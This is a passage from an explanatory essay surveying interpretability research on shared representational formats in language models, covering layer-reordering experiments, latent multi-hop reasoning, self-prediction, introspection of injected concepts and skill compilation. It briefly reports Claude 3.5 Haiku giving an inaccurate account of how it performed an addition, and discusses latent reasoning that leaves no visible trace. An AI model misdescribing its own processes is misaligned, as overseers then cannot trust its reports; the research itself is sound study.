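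In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark. They see close parallels with the brain's global workspace in limited capacity, wide connections, and the split between flexible and automatic tasks. They are especially struck that the J-space emerged from training without anyone designing it, and suggest that brains and artificial systems may both arrive at a global workspace because flexible processing requires it. Anthropic invited the commentary, and the study was still changing in response to their questions while they wrote it.

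Dehaene and Naccache also list differences. Brain activity loops back on itself and can sustain a thought, whereas a transformer passes each token through its layers once, although later tokens can draw on earlier ones. The brain's workspace probably has its own type of neuron, while J-lens vectors overlap with everything else in the same units. Information enters the brain's workspace all at once or not at all, and their first draft said the study hadn't shown this in the model. Gurnee and colleagues added the experiment with blended country names, which partly answers this objection. Dehaene and Naccache still think that competition for entry needs more work.

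Another of their suggestions came from tests that ask people to avoid the obvious answer. The researchers gave the model a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked it to name either the country or a different one. When they removed the "France" vector from the early part of the band, the model could still name France, but it was about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Removing the vector near the end of the band made the model less likely to say "France" in either case. So the same concept can serve different purposes at different depths.

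A further test, still preliminary, concerns information that a model has to retain. If every sequence that begins with "violin" ends with "river", the model can learn to predict the last word from the first. According to Dehaene and Naccache, removing the J-space made this harder when other words came in between, but not when the two words were adjacent. If the result holds up, a common format would help most when the part that writes information is far from the part that reads it, as expected if the format mainly carries information between distant parts.

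Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't shown that the processing outside the J-space consists of self-contained modules, like the theory's isolated processors. This matters for Ruthenis's view too, because it relies on components having private interiors. The line-breaking result shows that some information stays out of the common format, but not that it stays within one component. The J-lens also gives an unordered list of concepts. If a state contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", the list doesn't show whether the model has linked them, and a planner would need those links as well as the words.

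The commentary appeared in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), a collection that also includes a piece by Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind. According to the collection's introduction, Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on a model with publicly available weights. Those findings are therefore less likely to be a quirk of Anthropic's models.

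None of these experiments followed a model through its early training, so they show a common format but not what caused it. Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space in a model that had only learned to predict text, before any training as an assistant, but they don't know how early it appears or whether small models have one. One possible cause is the need to pass results between components. Gurnee and colleagues suggest another: a language model can act only by producing tokens, so a format close to its vocabulary needs little translation. They predict that a model that also generates images could develop a visual part of the workspace. If it did, that would suggest a model's outputs help determine which concepts get a common format.

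## Whether later layers can use what earlier layers write

The J-lens results suggest that a language model's format changes with depth, since a word's direction in the middle layers differs from its direction near the output. Researchers can test how much this matters by giving a layer a state it never received in training. If layers share a format, a layer should still work when given the output of a layer that normally runs much earlier or later.

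### Moving layers around

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) ran trained models with their layers rearranged. They worked mainly with BERT and Meta's Llama 2 language models. The Llama 2 models got no further training, so their layers couldn't adapt. Each experiment changed a block of middle layers and left the layers at both ends alone. The table lists the changes from least to most harmful.

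| Change to the middle layers | What a middle layer receives |
| --- | --- |
| Run side by side three times, averaging the outputs each time | The block's input, then the averages |
| Shuffled | The output of an arbitrary middle layer |
| Reversed | The output of the layer that normally comes after it |
| Run side by side once | The same input as all the others |
| Skipped | Nothing, because the block's input goes straight to the layers after it |
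| Replaced with copies of the central layer | The output of another copy |

With most of these changes, performance fell gradually as the block grew, but with copies of the central layer it soon fell to chance. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation but do different jobs. Changes to the first and last few layers did much more harm, and reordering hurt Pythia more than Llama 2.

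Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, made smaller changes to more models. They deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers in 16 models from five families, the largest with 6.9 billion weights. The models kept 72–95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token, and swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them. Changes to the first layer were catastrophic in every model. Lad and colleagues explain that this layer converts a token's input vector into the form that the rest of the network uses, so it is effectively an extension of the input.

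### Other reasons why order might not matter

These results are weaker evidence for a common code than they seem. Suppose that layer f normally runs just before layer g. The stream x then becomes

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

in the normal order, and

x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))

after a swap. If both layers respond in proportion to their input and change it by at most 5%, deleting f removes a contribution of up to 5%. Swapping the two alters the result by at most 0.5%, because each layer's 5% response changes only by the 5% that the other layer added or failed to add. Small updates therefore make swaps milder than deletions, whatever code the layers use.

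Two layers can also swap places if neither reads the other's output. If f reads the first number in the stream and writes the second, while g reads the first and writes the third, their order makes no difference. If g reads the second number instead, it has to run after f, which writes that number. So a model whose layers relied heavily on one another's results should perform badly when the layers are reordered, even if they all used the same code.

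Sun and colleagues also found that the stream stays similar throughout the middle layers, as measured by the cosine of the angle between its states. This can happen even if no layer reuses another layer's directions. If a stream starts with length 1 and each of 20 layers adds a vector of length 0.1 at right angles to everything already there, the cosine between the first and last states is still 1/√1.2, or about 0.91.

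The side-by-side experiment looks more promising. On the second and third runs, each layer receives what all the others wrote, including layers that normally come after it, and performance improves. But averaging ten outputs shrinks each layer's contribution to a tenth, so repeating the block could help just by adding back what averaging removed. That would also explain why the best number of repeats rose roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the block.

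The rearrangements do show that the frame doesn't change abruptly from one middle layer to the next. If each layer used its own scrambled coordinates, a layer run out of order would misread everything, including what was in the stream before the block began. The architecture alone could explain this stability. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes earlier work in which image networks tolerated the loss of a layer if each layer added to a running state, as in a transformer, but not if each layer replaced the state.

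In Sun and colleagues' tests, performance fell most on mathematical problems. With the first and last 14 layers unchanged and the rest run in parallel, Llama 2 set up the right calculation for a clothing bill but worked out 3 × $16.50 as $50.50. Arithmetic probably needs one layer's result before the next layer can start, so the failure may have come from running the layers at the same time. To test whether later layers can use the format in which earlier layers write, researchers need a task in which a later layer must use one particular result from an earlier one.

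### The spouse of the performer of "Imagine"

Two-step questions are one such task. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" without writing out intermediate steps, a model has to recall that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and then that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon the bridge because he links the two facts.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied such questions in six Llama and Pythia models, all now old. They dropped any question that a model could still answer with "Imagine" or "the performer of" missing. To read an internal state, they copied it into a different prompt that led the model to describe whatever the state represented. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, correctly answered questions typically went through three stages:

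1. By about layer 8, the state at the word "Imagine" represented Lennon.
2. Around layer 15, attention carried information about him to the last word, "is".
3. By about layer 17, the state at "is" represented Yoko Ono.

These are averages over the cases in which the method worked. It found the bridge in only 49% of the questions that this model answered correctly.

The models also failed many questions even when they could recall both facts separately, and there are two obvious explanations. One is that the fact needed for the second step may be stored only in layers that have already run. A transformer's layers each run once per token, and no layer can retrieve a fact from another's weights. If only layers 5 to 10 store the fact about Lennon's marriage, the model can use it when the prompt contains his name, but not when his identity reaches the last word at layer 15. The other is that a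 later layer may store the fact but need a different input. Layer 20 might respond only to the representation the model forms when it processes Lennon's name, while the first step produces something else, such as a tendency to output the word "Lennon".

The explanations suggest different repairs. Moving the state to an earlier layer should help if the fact is in the wrong place, whereas changing the state's form without moving it should help if later layers can't use its current form.

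Biran and colleagues tried the first repair, which they call back-patching. They recorded the state at a late layer, inserted it at the same word in an earlier layer, and let the model continue. This corrected 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the word. It is also evidence that the layers share a common format, since an early layer could hardly use a later layer's state otherwise. But they counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so luck may account for some of the successes. The evidence that failures come from finding the bridge too late is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared at layer 8.9 on average in correct answers and 11.9 in failures, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

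### Models that use the same layers twice

If the problem is where facts are stored, a model that runs the same layers again should do better, because it can look up every stored fact again. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this with small transformers trained from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The models also trained on two-step questions, but 5% of the facts never appeared in any of them. The researchers then tested whether the models could chain these held-out facts.

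Ordinary transformers with four and eight layers failed completely at chaining the held-out facts. A model that ran four layers twice learned to do it after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and one that ran them four times needed about 2,000. The eight-layer model could find the bridge between the two facts but didn't complete the second step. Kohli and colleagues point out that nothing in training pushed it to store the held-out facts in its later layers, because a copy in the early layers was enough for every training question that used them. They report that Wang and colleagues (2024) found the same failure in ordinary transformers, which could chain facts only if those facts had appeared in other two-step questions, and then only after very long training.

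Sun and colleagues' copies of the central layer failed badly, whereas these repeated layers work, because training includes the repetition. Training therefore favours output from the last layer that the first layer can use. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that this pressure can work only partly. Their model learned two sets of 5,000 invented facts about different entities, but saw two-step questions about only the first set during training. Running its layers twice, it correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the first set, but only 8.3% about the second.

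Location can't easily explain this gap, because the model recalled each individual fact within one run. Applying the model's own output matrix to the state after the first run gave the correct bridge with near certainty for both sets. But the state pointed well away from that entity's input vector, with a cosine of about 0.33 for the first set and 0.27 for the second. At 0.27, only about 7% of the state's squared length lies in the direction of the input vector. That can be enough to give the right entity the highest score, but the second run takes the whole state as input.

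Fu and colleagues then changed the form of the state without any further training. Between the two runs, they replaced the bridge state h with a mixture

h′ = (1 − α)h + α·norm(e_b)

where e_b is the input vector of the entity that the state scored highest and norm rescales it. With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second set rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α near 0.5, it approached 100% on both sets. The mixture also dilutes whatever else the state contained, so part of the gain could come from removing interference. In either case, the facts and their location stayed the same, which makes this strong evidence that format alone can stop a model from chaining facts.

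A difference between the two studies may show when training standardises a format. Each entity in Kohli and colleagues' data had about 20 facts, and on average only one was held out. Most entities could therefore serve as bridges in training with their other facts, and the model could apply the resulting format to the held-out one. Entities in Fu and colleagues' second set never served as bridges, so nothing in training pushed their states into the form that the second run needed. On this reading, training standardises a representation where components already depend on it, and the benefit spreads to other facts about the same entity but only weakly to other entities.

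Fu and colleagues then built the translation into the architecture by adding the decoded input vector to the state between runs. The new design reached near-perfect accuracy in fewer training steps and learned real text better than other looped models. But reusing layers has drawbacks. Kohli and colleagues found that too many runs can spoil an answer the model had already reached. They also describe work by Saunshi and colleagues (2025), who trained looped models on 250 billion tokens of text and found that they were better at reasoning but worse at memorising than ordinary models of the same effective depth.

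### Facts that a model can state but not use

Facts that a language model learns late provide another test. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they could succeed if one of the two facts came from their original training. Fine-tuning may have stored the invented facts in the wrong layers or in the wrong form, but this result alone doesn't show which.

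Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan. The model will say so when asked, but when asked for the head of state of that person's country, it often names the old country's. On 213 questions of this kind, the fine-tuned models scored about 30%. Before fine-tuning, the models scored 51–54% on the same questions, with answers based on the original facts.

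The second step still worked. Shi took the original model's state for a country's name in a neutral sentence ("This is about Japan") and inserted it at the phrase describing the person's country. In Qwen2.5, this raised the score on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from 21–28% to about 55%, while inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. Without the insertion, the state at that phrase usually still resembled the old country more than the new one in the layers the second step uses. Fine-tuning had mostly changed what happens near the output, too late for the second step to use the new word.

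So far, location and format are mixed up, because the new fact both arrives late and looks like a word to be said. A further experiment kept the place fixed. Shi added a term to the loss that pulled the state h at the descriptive phrase towards a chosen target e:

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

The layer and the strength of the pull stayed the same, and only the target changed.

| Target for the phrase "the person's country" | Two-step questions answered correctly |
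| --- | --- |
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 30% |
| The model's state when it reads "Japan" | 62–71% |
| The vector that scores "Japan" as an output | 22–23% |
| The input vector for "Japan" | 25–27% |
| The model's state when it reads an unrelated name | 15–23% |

The second and third targets after ordinary fine-tuning also identify Japan, but the layers that read the phrase couldn't use them. Fu and colleagues' repair succeeded with an input vector because the second run began at the first layer, which normally receives input vectors. In both studies, the form that worked was the one the reading layers normally receive. This favours a format shared by many facts but specific to a depth, and it fits the drift in the J-lens vectors.

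Shi calls the method Legible and reports that it lets models chain new facts more often than the original models do. The scores call for some caution because any answer containing the right name counts as correct. Stricter scoring lowers Legible's result in Qwen2.5 from 71% to 50% and the original model's from 54% to 35%, which leaves a similar gap. On invented people from Balesni and colleagues' benchmark, the method raised Llama 3's score from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the bridge.

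### More recent language models

A fair test of chaining needs questions that a model cannot answer by association alone. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it can answer without using the year or the Games. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

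In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models could link largely unrelated facts without writing out their reasoning. One question asks which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death (he died at 86, so the answer is radon). Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. On two-step questions, GPT-4 scored 9.7%, Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 60%. On three-step questions they scored 3.9%, 7% and 34%, and no model did much better than chance with four steps. Gemini's scores are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without this showing. The tests don't cover models released after January 2026.

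Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro scored best with filler, a count from 1 to 300 after the question. Without it, Gemini got 46% of two-step questions right. Filler can't carry a result from a late layer back to an early one, because attention at each layer reads only what other tokens hold at that same layer. It lets the model do more work in parallel, which might help it find the bridge (the answer to the first step) in fewer layers or give it more chances to recall each fact. Some failures can therefore be fixed without new storage or a new format.

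A model may struggle to use a result that it can compute. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly added two recalled numbers, such as an age at death and an atomic number, 85.7% of the time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled a similar sum, it succeeded only 7.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate fell from 89% to 36%. The drop could come from where the model represents the sum or the format it uses, and nobody has yet tried Fu and colleagues' or Shi's repairs on these models.

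When the facts are in the prompt, it doesn't matter where the weights store them, because every layer can access the prompt through attention. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. Even models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, didn't reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Opus 4.5 did far better on a similar task, and it followed two and three steps perfectly when Greenblatt repeated the question and supplied a table for every step. Failure on the simpler birth-year task is therefore not a fixed limit of transformers, though the comparison doesn't show what Opus 4.5 learned.

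Models may not always work through the steps in order, either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that in a substantial share of questions, Llama 3's final answer could be decoded at an earlier layer than the first bridge, and that this happened more often in longer chains. The model might have used a shortcut or worked on several steps at once. But a decoder can also miss a bridge that later layers read easily. Fu and colleagues' study found the opposite mismatch, in which the decoder recognised a bridge that the second run could hardly use.

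## Whether components need to model one another

A later layer needs an earlier layer's result in a form it can use, but it doesn't need information about how the earlier layer computed it. "Modelling" another component can mean reacting to its output, predicting that output, representing the goal it serves, or holding information about how it works inside. Pope's claim that circuits must interpret one another's representations requires only that they react to outputs. Ruthenis can accept that claim and still deny that any heuristic needs to do the other three.

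### Two heuristics and one piece of food

An animal's heuristics might pull it towards food with a strength of 40 and away from a nearby noise with a strength of 60. A connection in each direction subtracts one heuristic's initial strength from the other's, and negative results count as zero. Feeding drops to zero, flight drops to 20, and the animal runs. Each heuristic reacts only to a single number, so flight would also have dropped to 20 if the 40 had come from a mating heuristic.

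The connection's weight in a sense records that the two heuristics conflict, but no other component can access this information. The other relations become useful when a reaction would come too late, or when neither heuristic produces the best action.

| Relation | Information about the flight heuristic | What it makes possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reacting to its output | Its strength is now 60 | The animal runs instead of half-running and half-eating |
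| Predicting its output | It is about to fire | The animal can stop before it reaches for the food |
| Representing its goal | It keeps predators at a distance | A planner can find an action that serves both goals, such as grabbing the food and eating it elsewhere |
| Knowing how it works | It responds to rustling | A planner can foresee that a silent owl won't set it off |

A component can have one kind of information about another without the others. It may be able to predict a heuristic from its past firings without having information about the heuristic's goal. Similarly, a planner could represent a chess heuristic's goal of winning without being able to predict its next move.

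### Networks that predict their own activity

In the earlier example of the shopper and the donuts, a prediction error pushed the heuristic to change as well as the predictor. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, tested this by giving image and text classifiers a second task. Besides its usual answer, each network had to output a prediction of the activity in one or more of its own layers. The loss became

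L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n) |â − a|²

where L_c is the classification loss, a is the activity of the n chosen neurons, â is the network's prediction of it, and w_c and w_s set the importance of the two tasks.

The networks learned to recognise handwritten digits, sort small colour photographs into ten categories, or judge whether film reviews were positive. Premakumar and colleagues trained each version ten times and measured its complexity using the spread of the weights in the final layer, where a narrower spread means more weights near zero. They also measured the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), a quantity from singular learning theory that roughly indicates how many parameters a network effectively uses. Before measuring, they removed the self-prediction outputs so that the networks they compared had the same shape.

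Self-prediction narrowed the spread of the weights and lowered the RLCT on all three tasks, and the RLCT generally fell further as w_s rose. The exceptions were the two smallest digit networks, which stopped learning the digits properly at the two highest settings of w_s. For the photographs, raising w_s didn't steadily narrow the spread of the weights. Accuracy on the images mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, and accuracy on the reviews rose a little.

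These changes don't have to come from anything like self-knowledge. In the digit networks, the final layer reads the hidden layer and has to predict that same hidden layer. It could do this perfectly by copying, with a weight of 1 from each neuron to its own prediction and 0 everywhere else, however tangled the hidden activity is. Early in training, before the layer has learned to copy, its predictions are probably close to zero, and the extra loss is then roughly

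(w_s / n) |a|²

which is just a penalty on strong activity. If a neuron's activity is 2 and the prediction is 0, the squared error is 4, and halving the activity cuts it to 1.

The study compared the self-predicting networks only with networks that had no second task. A better control would add a plain penalty on activity, or have each network predict a different network, whose activity it can't simplify. A penalty on activity doesn't fully explain the results, though, because weaker activity would need larger output weights to produce equally confident answers, and the spread of those weights shrank. The self-predicting networks may have been less confident, which wouldn't show up in their accuracy.

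Even if self-prediction did make the networks simpler, neither measure tests legibility. A network can use few effective parameters and still pass messages in a code that only one reader can use.

### Attention that another network can recognise

According to attention schema theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema, which helps it control that attention and understand other people's. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023), Liu, Bolotta and colleagues built such schemas into groups of artificial agents and reported a preliminary result that agents performed best when the schema worked as a recurrent internal control. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), Farrell, Ziman and Graziano adapted the design to test whether a network with a schema is easier for other networks to read.

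The researchers trained networks to tell two kinds of image apart, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some networks also learned to predict their own attention, meaning how strongly each patch of the image drew on every other patch. This prediction task counted for 5% of the training objective. The researchers then recorded the attention of one network, the sender, and made a shuffled copy of each recording. They retrained the last part of another network, the receiver, to distinguish genuine recordings from shuffled ones, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

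| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender with a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without a schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

On average, a schema in the sender raised accuracy by 22 points and one in the receiver by 6. The schema therefore did more to make a network recognisable than to help it recognise others.

But besides predicting attention, these schemas switched off some of the attention scores, and Farrell and colleagues recorded the sparser pattern that remained. Sparse patterns can make shuffling much easier to spot. If a network spreads its attention evenly over five patches, shuffling the scores changes nothing. If it always splits its attention evenly between the first two patches and ignores the other three, nine of the ten possible arrangements look wrong. The experiment lacked a necessary control, a network that masks its attention without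 predicting it. Farrell and colleagues found that schema networks were no better at learning a new image task, which makes a general benefit from the extra machinery less likely but doesn't rule out masking as the explanation.

The receiver also learned very little about the sender. It could tell whether a recording was genuine, but its task did not require it to infer what the sender was attending to.

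In another experiment, two networks coloured in a picture together. They earned a joint reward for newly coloured pixels and lost some of it when both chose the same pixel on the same turn. Average rewards were 1.76 for pairs without schemas, 1.91 when one network had a schema and 2.04 when both did. In the mixed pairs, the schema network coloured few pixels and its partner coloured many. Farrell and colleagues infer that the partner found the schema network easier to predict. But the partner would rarely collide with a network that colours few pixels, even if it couldn't predict that network's choices.

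In all these experiments, the designers supplied the extra objective. An ordinary classifier's loss doesn't compare the network's activity with a prediction of that activity. Training an agent to predict its own future, as in the shopper's case, is closer to self-prediction, but it mainly rewards predicting what a heuristic will do. Language models start even further from self-prediction, because they first learn to predict text that others wrote.

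### A model's account of its own addition

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using a rough estimate and a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, as taught in schools. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The components that produced the explanation apparently had no usable description of the ones that did the sum.

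This is only one example, but it's what one would expect if training rewards only correct sums and plausible text. An accurate account would have been worse at predicting what people write about addition. The components could still combine their results into the right answer, so the example supports Ruthenis's claim that components can coordinate without modelling one another.

Training can teach a language model to predict its own behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict properties of their hypothetical behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, and that the predictions changed when researchers changed the models' behaviour. This is evidence that a model can use information about itself that isn't in the training data. It doesn't require a separate self-model, though, because a model might start to compute the answer it would give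 and then read off the property, much as a planner might run a heuristic on an imagined scene.

Other studies have found that models can identify tendencies they acquired in training. Some of these self-reports might not involve one component inspecting another either. Training that makes a model's choices more reckless could also make it more likely to call itself reckless, because the same change to its weights affects both.

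### Noticing an injected concept

Researchers can test whether a report depends on an internal state by changing the state and checking whether the report changes. Lindsey (2026) did this with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He built a vector for each concept from the same kind of "Tell me about" prompt that Gurnee and colleagues used, then added it to the residual stream while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

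At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. None of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, which is evidence against a general bias towards agreement.

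After an injection of "ocean" in one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. The concept affected the components that choose words without triggering whatever produces a report of an injection. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a practical use. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's states from before that answer, the model accepted the word as intended. The model apparently used its earlier internal state to judge whether it had produced the word. If so, one process can read what another left behind without any knowledge of how the other works.

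*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma3-27B, an openly available model, detects injected concepts. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to unusual changes in the residual stream and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise push the model to answer "no". Different concepts activate different early features, but these suppress a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

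The circuit needs some sensitivity to what is normal for the context, which is a weak form of prediction, but it can signal that something is wrong without identifying the cause. It does not give the model a description of the components that process the injected concept.

The same work shows that standard training can create machinery that monitors internal states, even though none of its objectives specifies this. In OLMo-3.1-32B, neither the model trained only to predict text nor the version fine-tuned on example answers could tell injections from controls. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Training on the preferred answers alone didn't produce it, but preference data from any of several domains did, so the ability seems to be a by-product of learning from comparisons.

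Much of this machinery stays hidden in normal use. Removing a direction linked to refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Separately, adding a single trained vector to the model's states raised detection by 75 points on concepts that weren't used to train the vector. One fixed vector could hardly give the model information about how its components work, so most of what detection requires must already have been in the model.

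Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar gap in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. By default the model denied that anyone had injected a concept into its earlier context, although its middle layers carried clear signs of detection that weakened near the output. Giving the model a document that argued AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The prompt also increased, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, the information in the model's responses about which of nine concepts was present. If the nine were equally likely, perfect identification would give about 3.17 bits. A planner could therefore have information about other components that a model's answers don't reveal, so asking the model isn't enough to test Ruthenis's claim.

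### Would a planner investigate the rest of the system?

Ruthenis expects the planner to learn mainly what heuristics are for. In *Value Formation*, he suggests the planner could summarise each heuristic as a variable in the world-model and a target value, with an activation strength that grows as the variable moves away from the target. The summary of a chess heuristic, for example, would give winning the game as its goal, whatever the agent's reasons for playing. Such summaries could be short even if the heuristic's internal workings are messy.

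Finding the right goal may still be hard. A heuristic that leads an animal to a riverbank on hot days could serve drinking or keeping cool in the shade. To find out which, the planner would have to imagine places where the water and the shade are far apart. Ruthenis also thinks the planner can't observe its own activity without a separate feedback loop that summarises that activity and returns the summary as input. The circuit in Gemma is much narrower than such a loop, because it passes on something closer to an alarm than to a summary.

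The closest experiment to the investigation he describes is in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026). Tomaszewski built a network whose organisation he knew, but didn't give that information to the learning procedure. The system disabled or altered its own components, observed how its performance changed, and learned to predict the effects of changes it hadn't tried.

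Testing components one at a time isn't enough to predict the effect of removing several together. Suppose either of two components can do a certain job. Removing one doesn't affect performance, but removing both lowers it by 0.6, whereas adding up the separate effects predicts no loss. Tomaszewski therefore had the system test pairs too. Increasing the number of tested pairs from 4 to 56 cut its average prediction error on untested changes from 0.0335 to 0.0148. When he scrambled which result went with which change, the error was about five times as high, so the predictions depended on real relations between the components. However, the number of possible tests grows quickly with the size of the group, since 100 components form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

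The system identified components that could replace one another, but it didn't reliably find pairs whose effects depended on working together. Using its predictions to choose structural changes reduced the shortfall from the best available choice by 32% compared with ignoring them, but did not significantly outperform a simpler policy that used the recorded test results directly. In an image classifier, the approach made the network no more robust than a direct search for repairs with the same budget.

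These failures matter for Ruthenis because his argument assumes that reverse-engineering is worthwhile. If a record of past tests works just as well, a greedy training process is unlikely to produce anything more elaborate. Reverse-engineering may become more useful as systems become more complex. In *On the Origins of Self-Modeling*, Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that the advantage of a self-model over direct learning rose with the number of ways a robot could move, with an R² of 0.90. Those self-models described the robot's body rather than its heuristics, but both kinds of model let a planner try out actions internally before taking them.

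Ruthenis's claim that a planner would reverse-engineer the rest of the system is plausible but unproven. Tomaszewski's results show that a system can learn useful facts about its own parts by testing them, but he designed the testing procedure, so the results don't show that training would produce it. The effect of preference training makes it somewhat more likely that self-monitoring can appear without a designer intending it. But detecting an unusual state is much easier than working out a heuristic's purpose and then planning with it.

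A suitable test would need an agent with an identifiable planner, trained only on an ordinary task. Suppose its reflexes make it avoid blue tiles, which tend to collapse, but its world-model contains no link between blue tiles and danger. Researchers would freeze the agent's weights and run it for a long episode. If Ruthenis is right, the planner would try the reflex on imagined tiles, and a state linking blue tiles to danger would then appear in the world-model. The planner should be able to use that state where the reflex can't help, such as when choosing a route for another robot.

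Cutting the planner off from the reflex before these trials should prevent the new state from forming, while cutting it off afterwards should leave the knowledge intact. The weights are frozen, so training couldn't have made the reflex itself more legible in the meantime. If the link appeared only when training resumed and rewired the reflex, that would instead be evidence for the slower route, in which training makes heuristics legible one at a time.

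## The cost of making procedural knowledge explicit

Suppose the agent's planner tries the reflex on imagined tiles and works out that the blue ones collapse. The agent can now choose a safe route for another robot, but training first has to produce a planner capable of this investigation or make the reflex itself legible. Planning with the rule also takes longer than swerving. The rule may leave out detail, since the reflex might respond to forty shades of blue and a slight sag in the tile, whereas the rule includes only "blue". And if the planner starts using the rule to control the agent's steps, it may disturb a reflex that already worked.

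Training happens once, while the extra steps recur whenever the agent uses the rule. Lost detail matters only if the agent relies on the rule instead of the reflex, and interference matters only if the rule changes how the reflex runs. But an explicit rule lets the agent plan ahead, teach others and adapt the rule to new places, as the camper could.

### From skill to statement, and back again

The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith called the move from having a skill to being able to state it "representational redescription". Children first learn to do something without being able to describe what they are doing or why. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* explains that at this stage the knowledge is in the system but other processes can't use it. The child then builds new versions of it, each more explicit than the last. This takes time and often needs outside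 support, because no other process can read the procedure directly. This process is closer to Ruthenis's reverse-engineering than to a heuristic whose interior becomes legible.

Karmiloff-Smith tested the idea by asking children to draw a house or a person that doesn't exist. A child who can only run a drawing routine from start to finish should find it hard to change anything in the middle. *Children's Mental Models of Prenatal Development* lists language, mathematics and physics as areas in which the theory has found support. However, according to *Children's representation of specialized skilled movements*, later studies found that pre-schoolers don't follow rigid drawing procedures and can vary their drawings to some extent, contrary to several of the theory's predictions. Children evidently have some flexibility before a skill becomes explicit, so explicit knowledge is a little less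 valuable than the theory implies.

John Anderson's theory of skill describes the reverse process, in which practice turns stated facts, such as the instructions for a search engine, into a procedure. The procedure is faster and more accurate, but *Health Information Literacy and Competencies of Information Age Students* notes that it is also rigid, because people find it harder to respond to feedback on single steps or change their strategy.

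*Implementation Intention and Reminder Effects on Behavior Change* describes how ACT-R, Anderson's computer model of the mind, combines the if–then rules it acts on. Whenever two rules run in sequence, the model creates a new rule that has the same effect as both and can skip any memory search between them. For example, one rule might respond to "3 + 4" by looking up the sum, and the next might say the retrieved sum. The new rule is "given 3 + 4, say 7".

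The new rule doesn't take over at once. The model keeps an estimate U of how useful each rule is and moves it towards the reward R after each use:

U ← U + α(R − U)

Suppose that α is 0.2, the new rule starts at 0 and earns a reward of 10, and the old pair of rules is worth 8 because it takes longer. The new rule's estimate passes 8 after eight uses. For a sum that comes up only twice, the system would keep using the slower pair.

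Compilation also reduces generality. The original pair works for any sum in memory, but each compiled rule works for only one, so the 100 sums of two single digits need 100 compiled rules. A skill that began as one general method can therefore end up looking like the narrow arithmetic rules in Llama 3, and finding a disorderly set of rules doesn't show that the system never had a tidy one.

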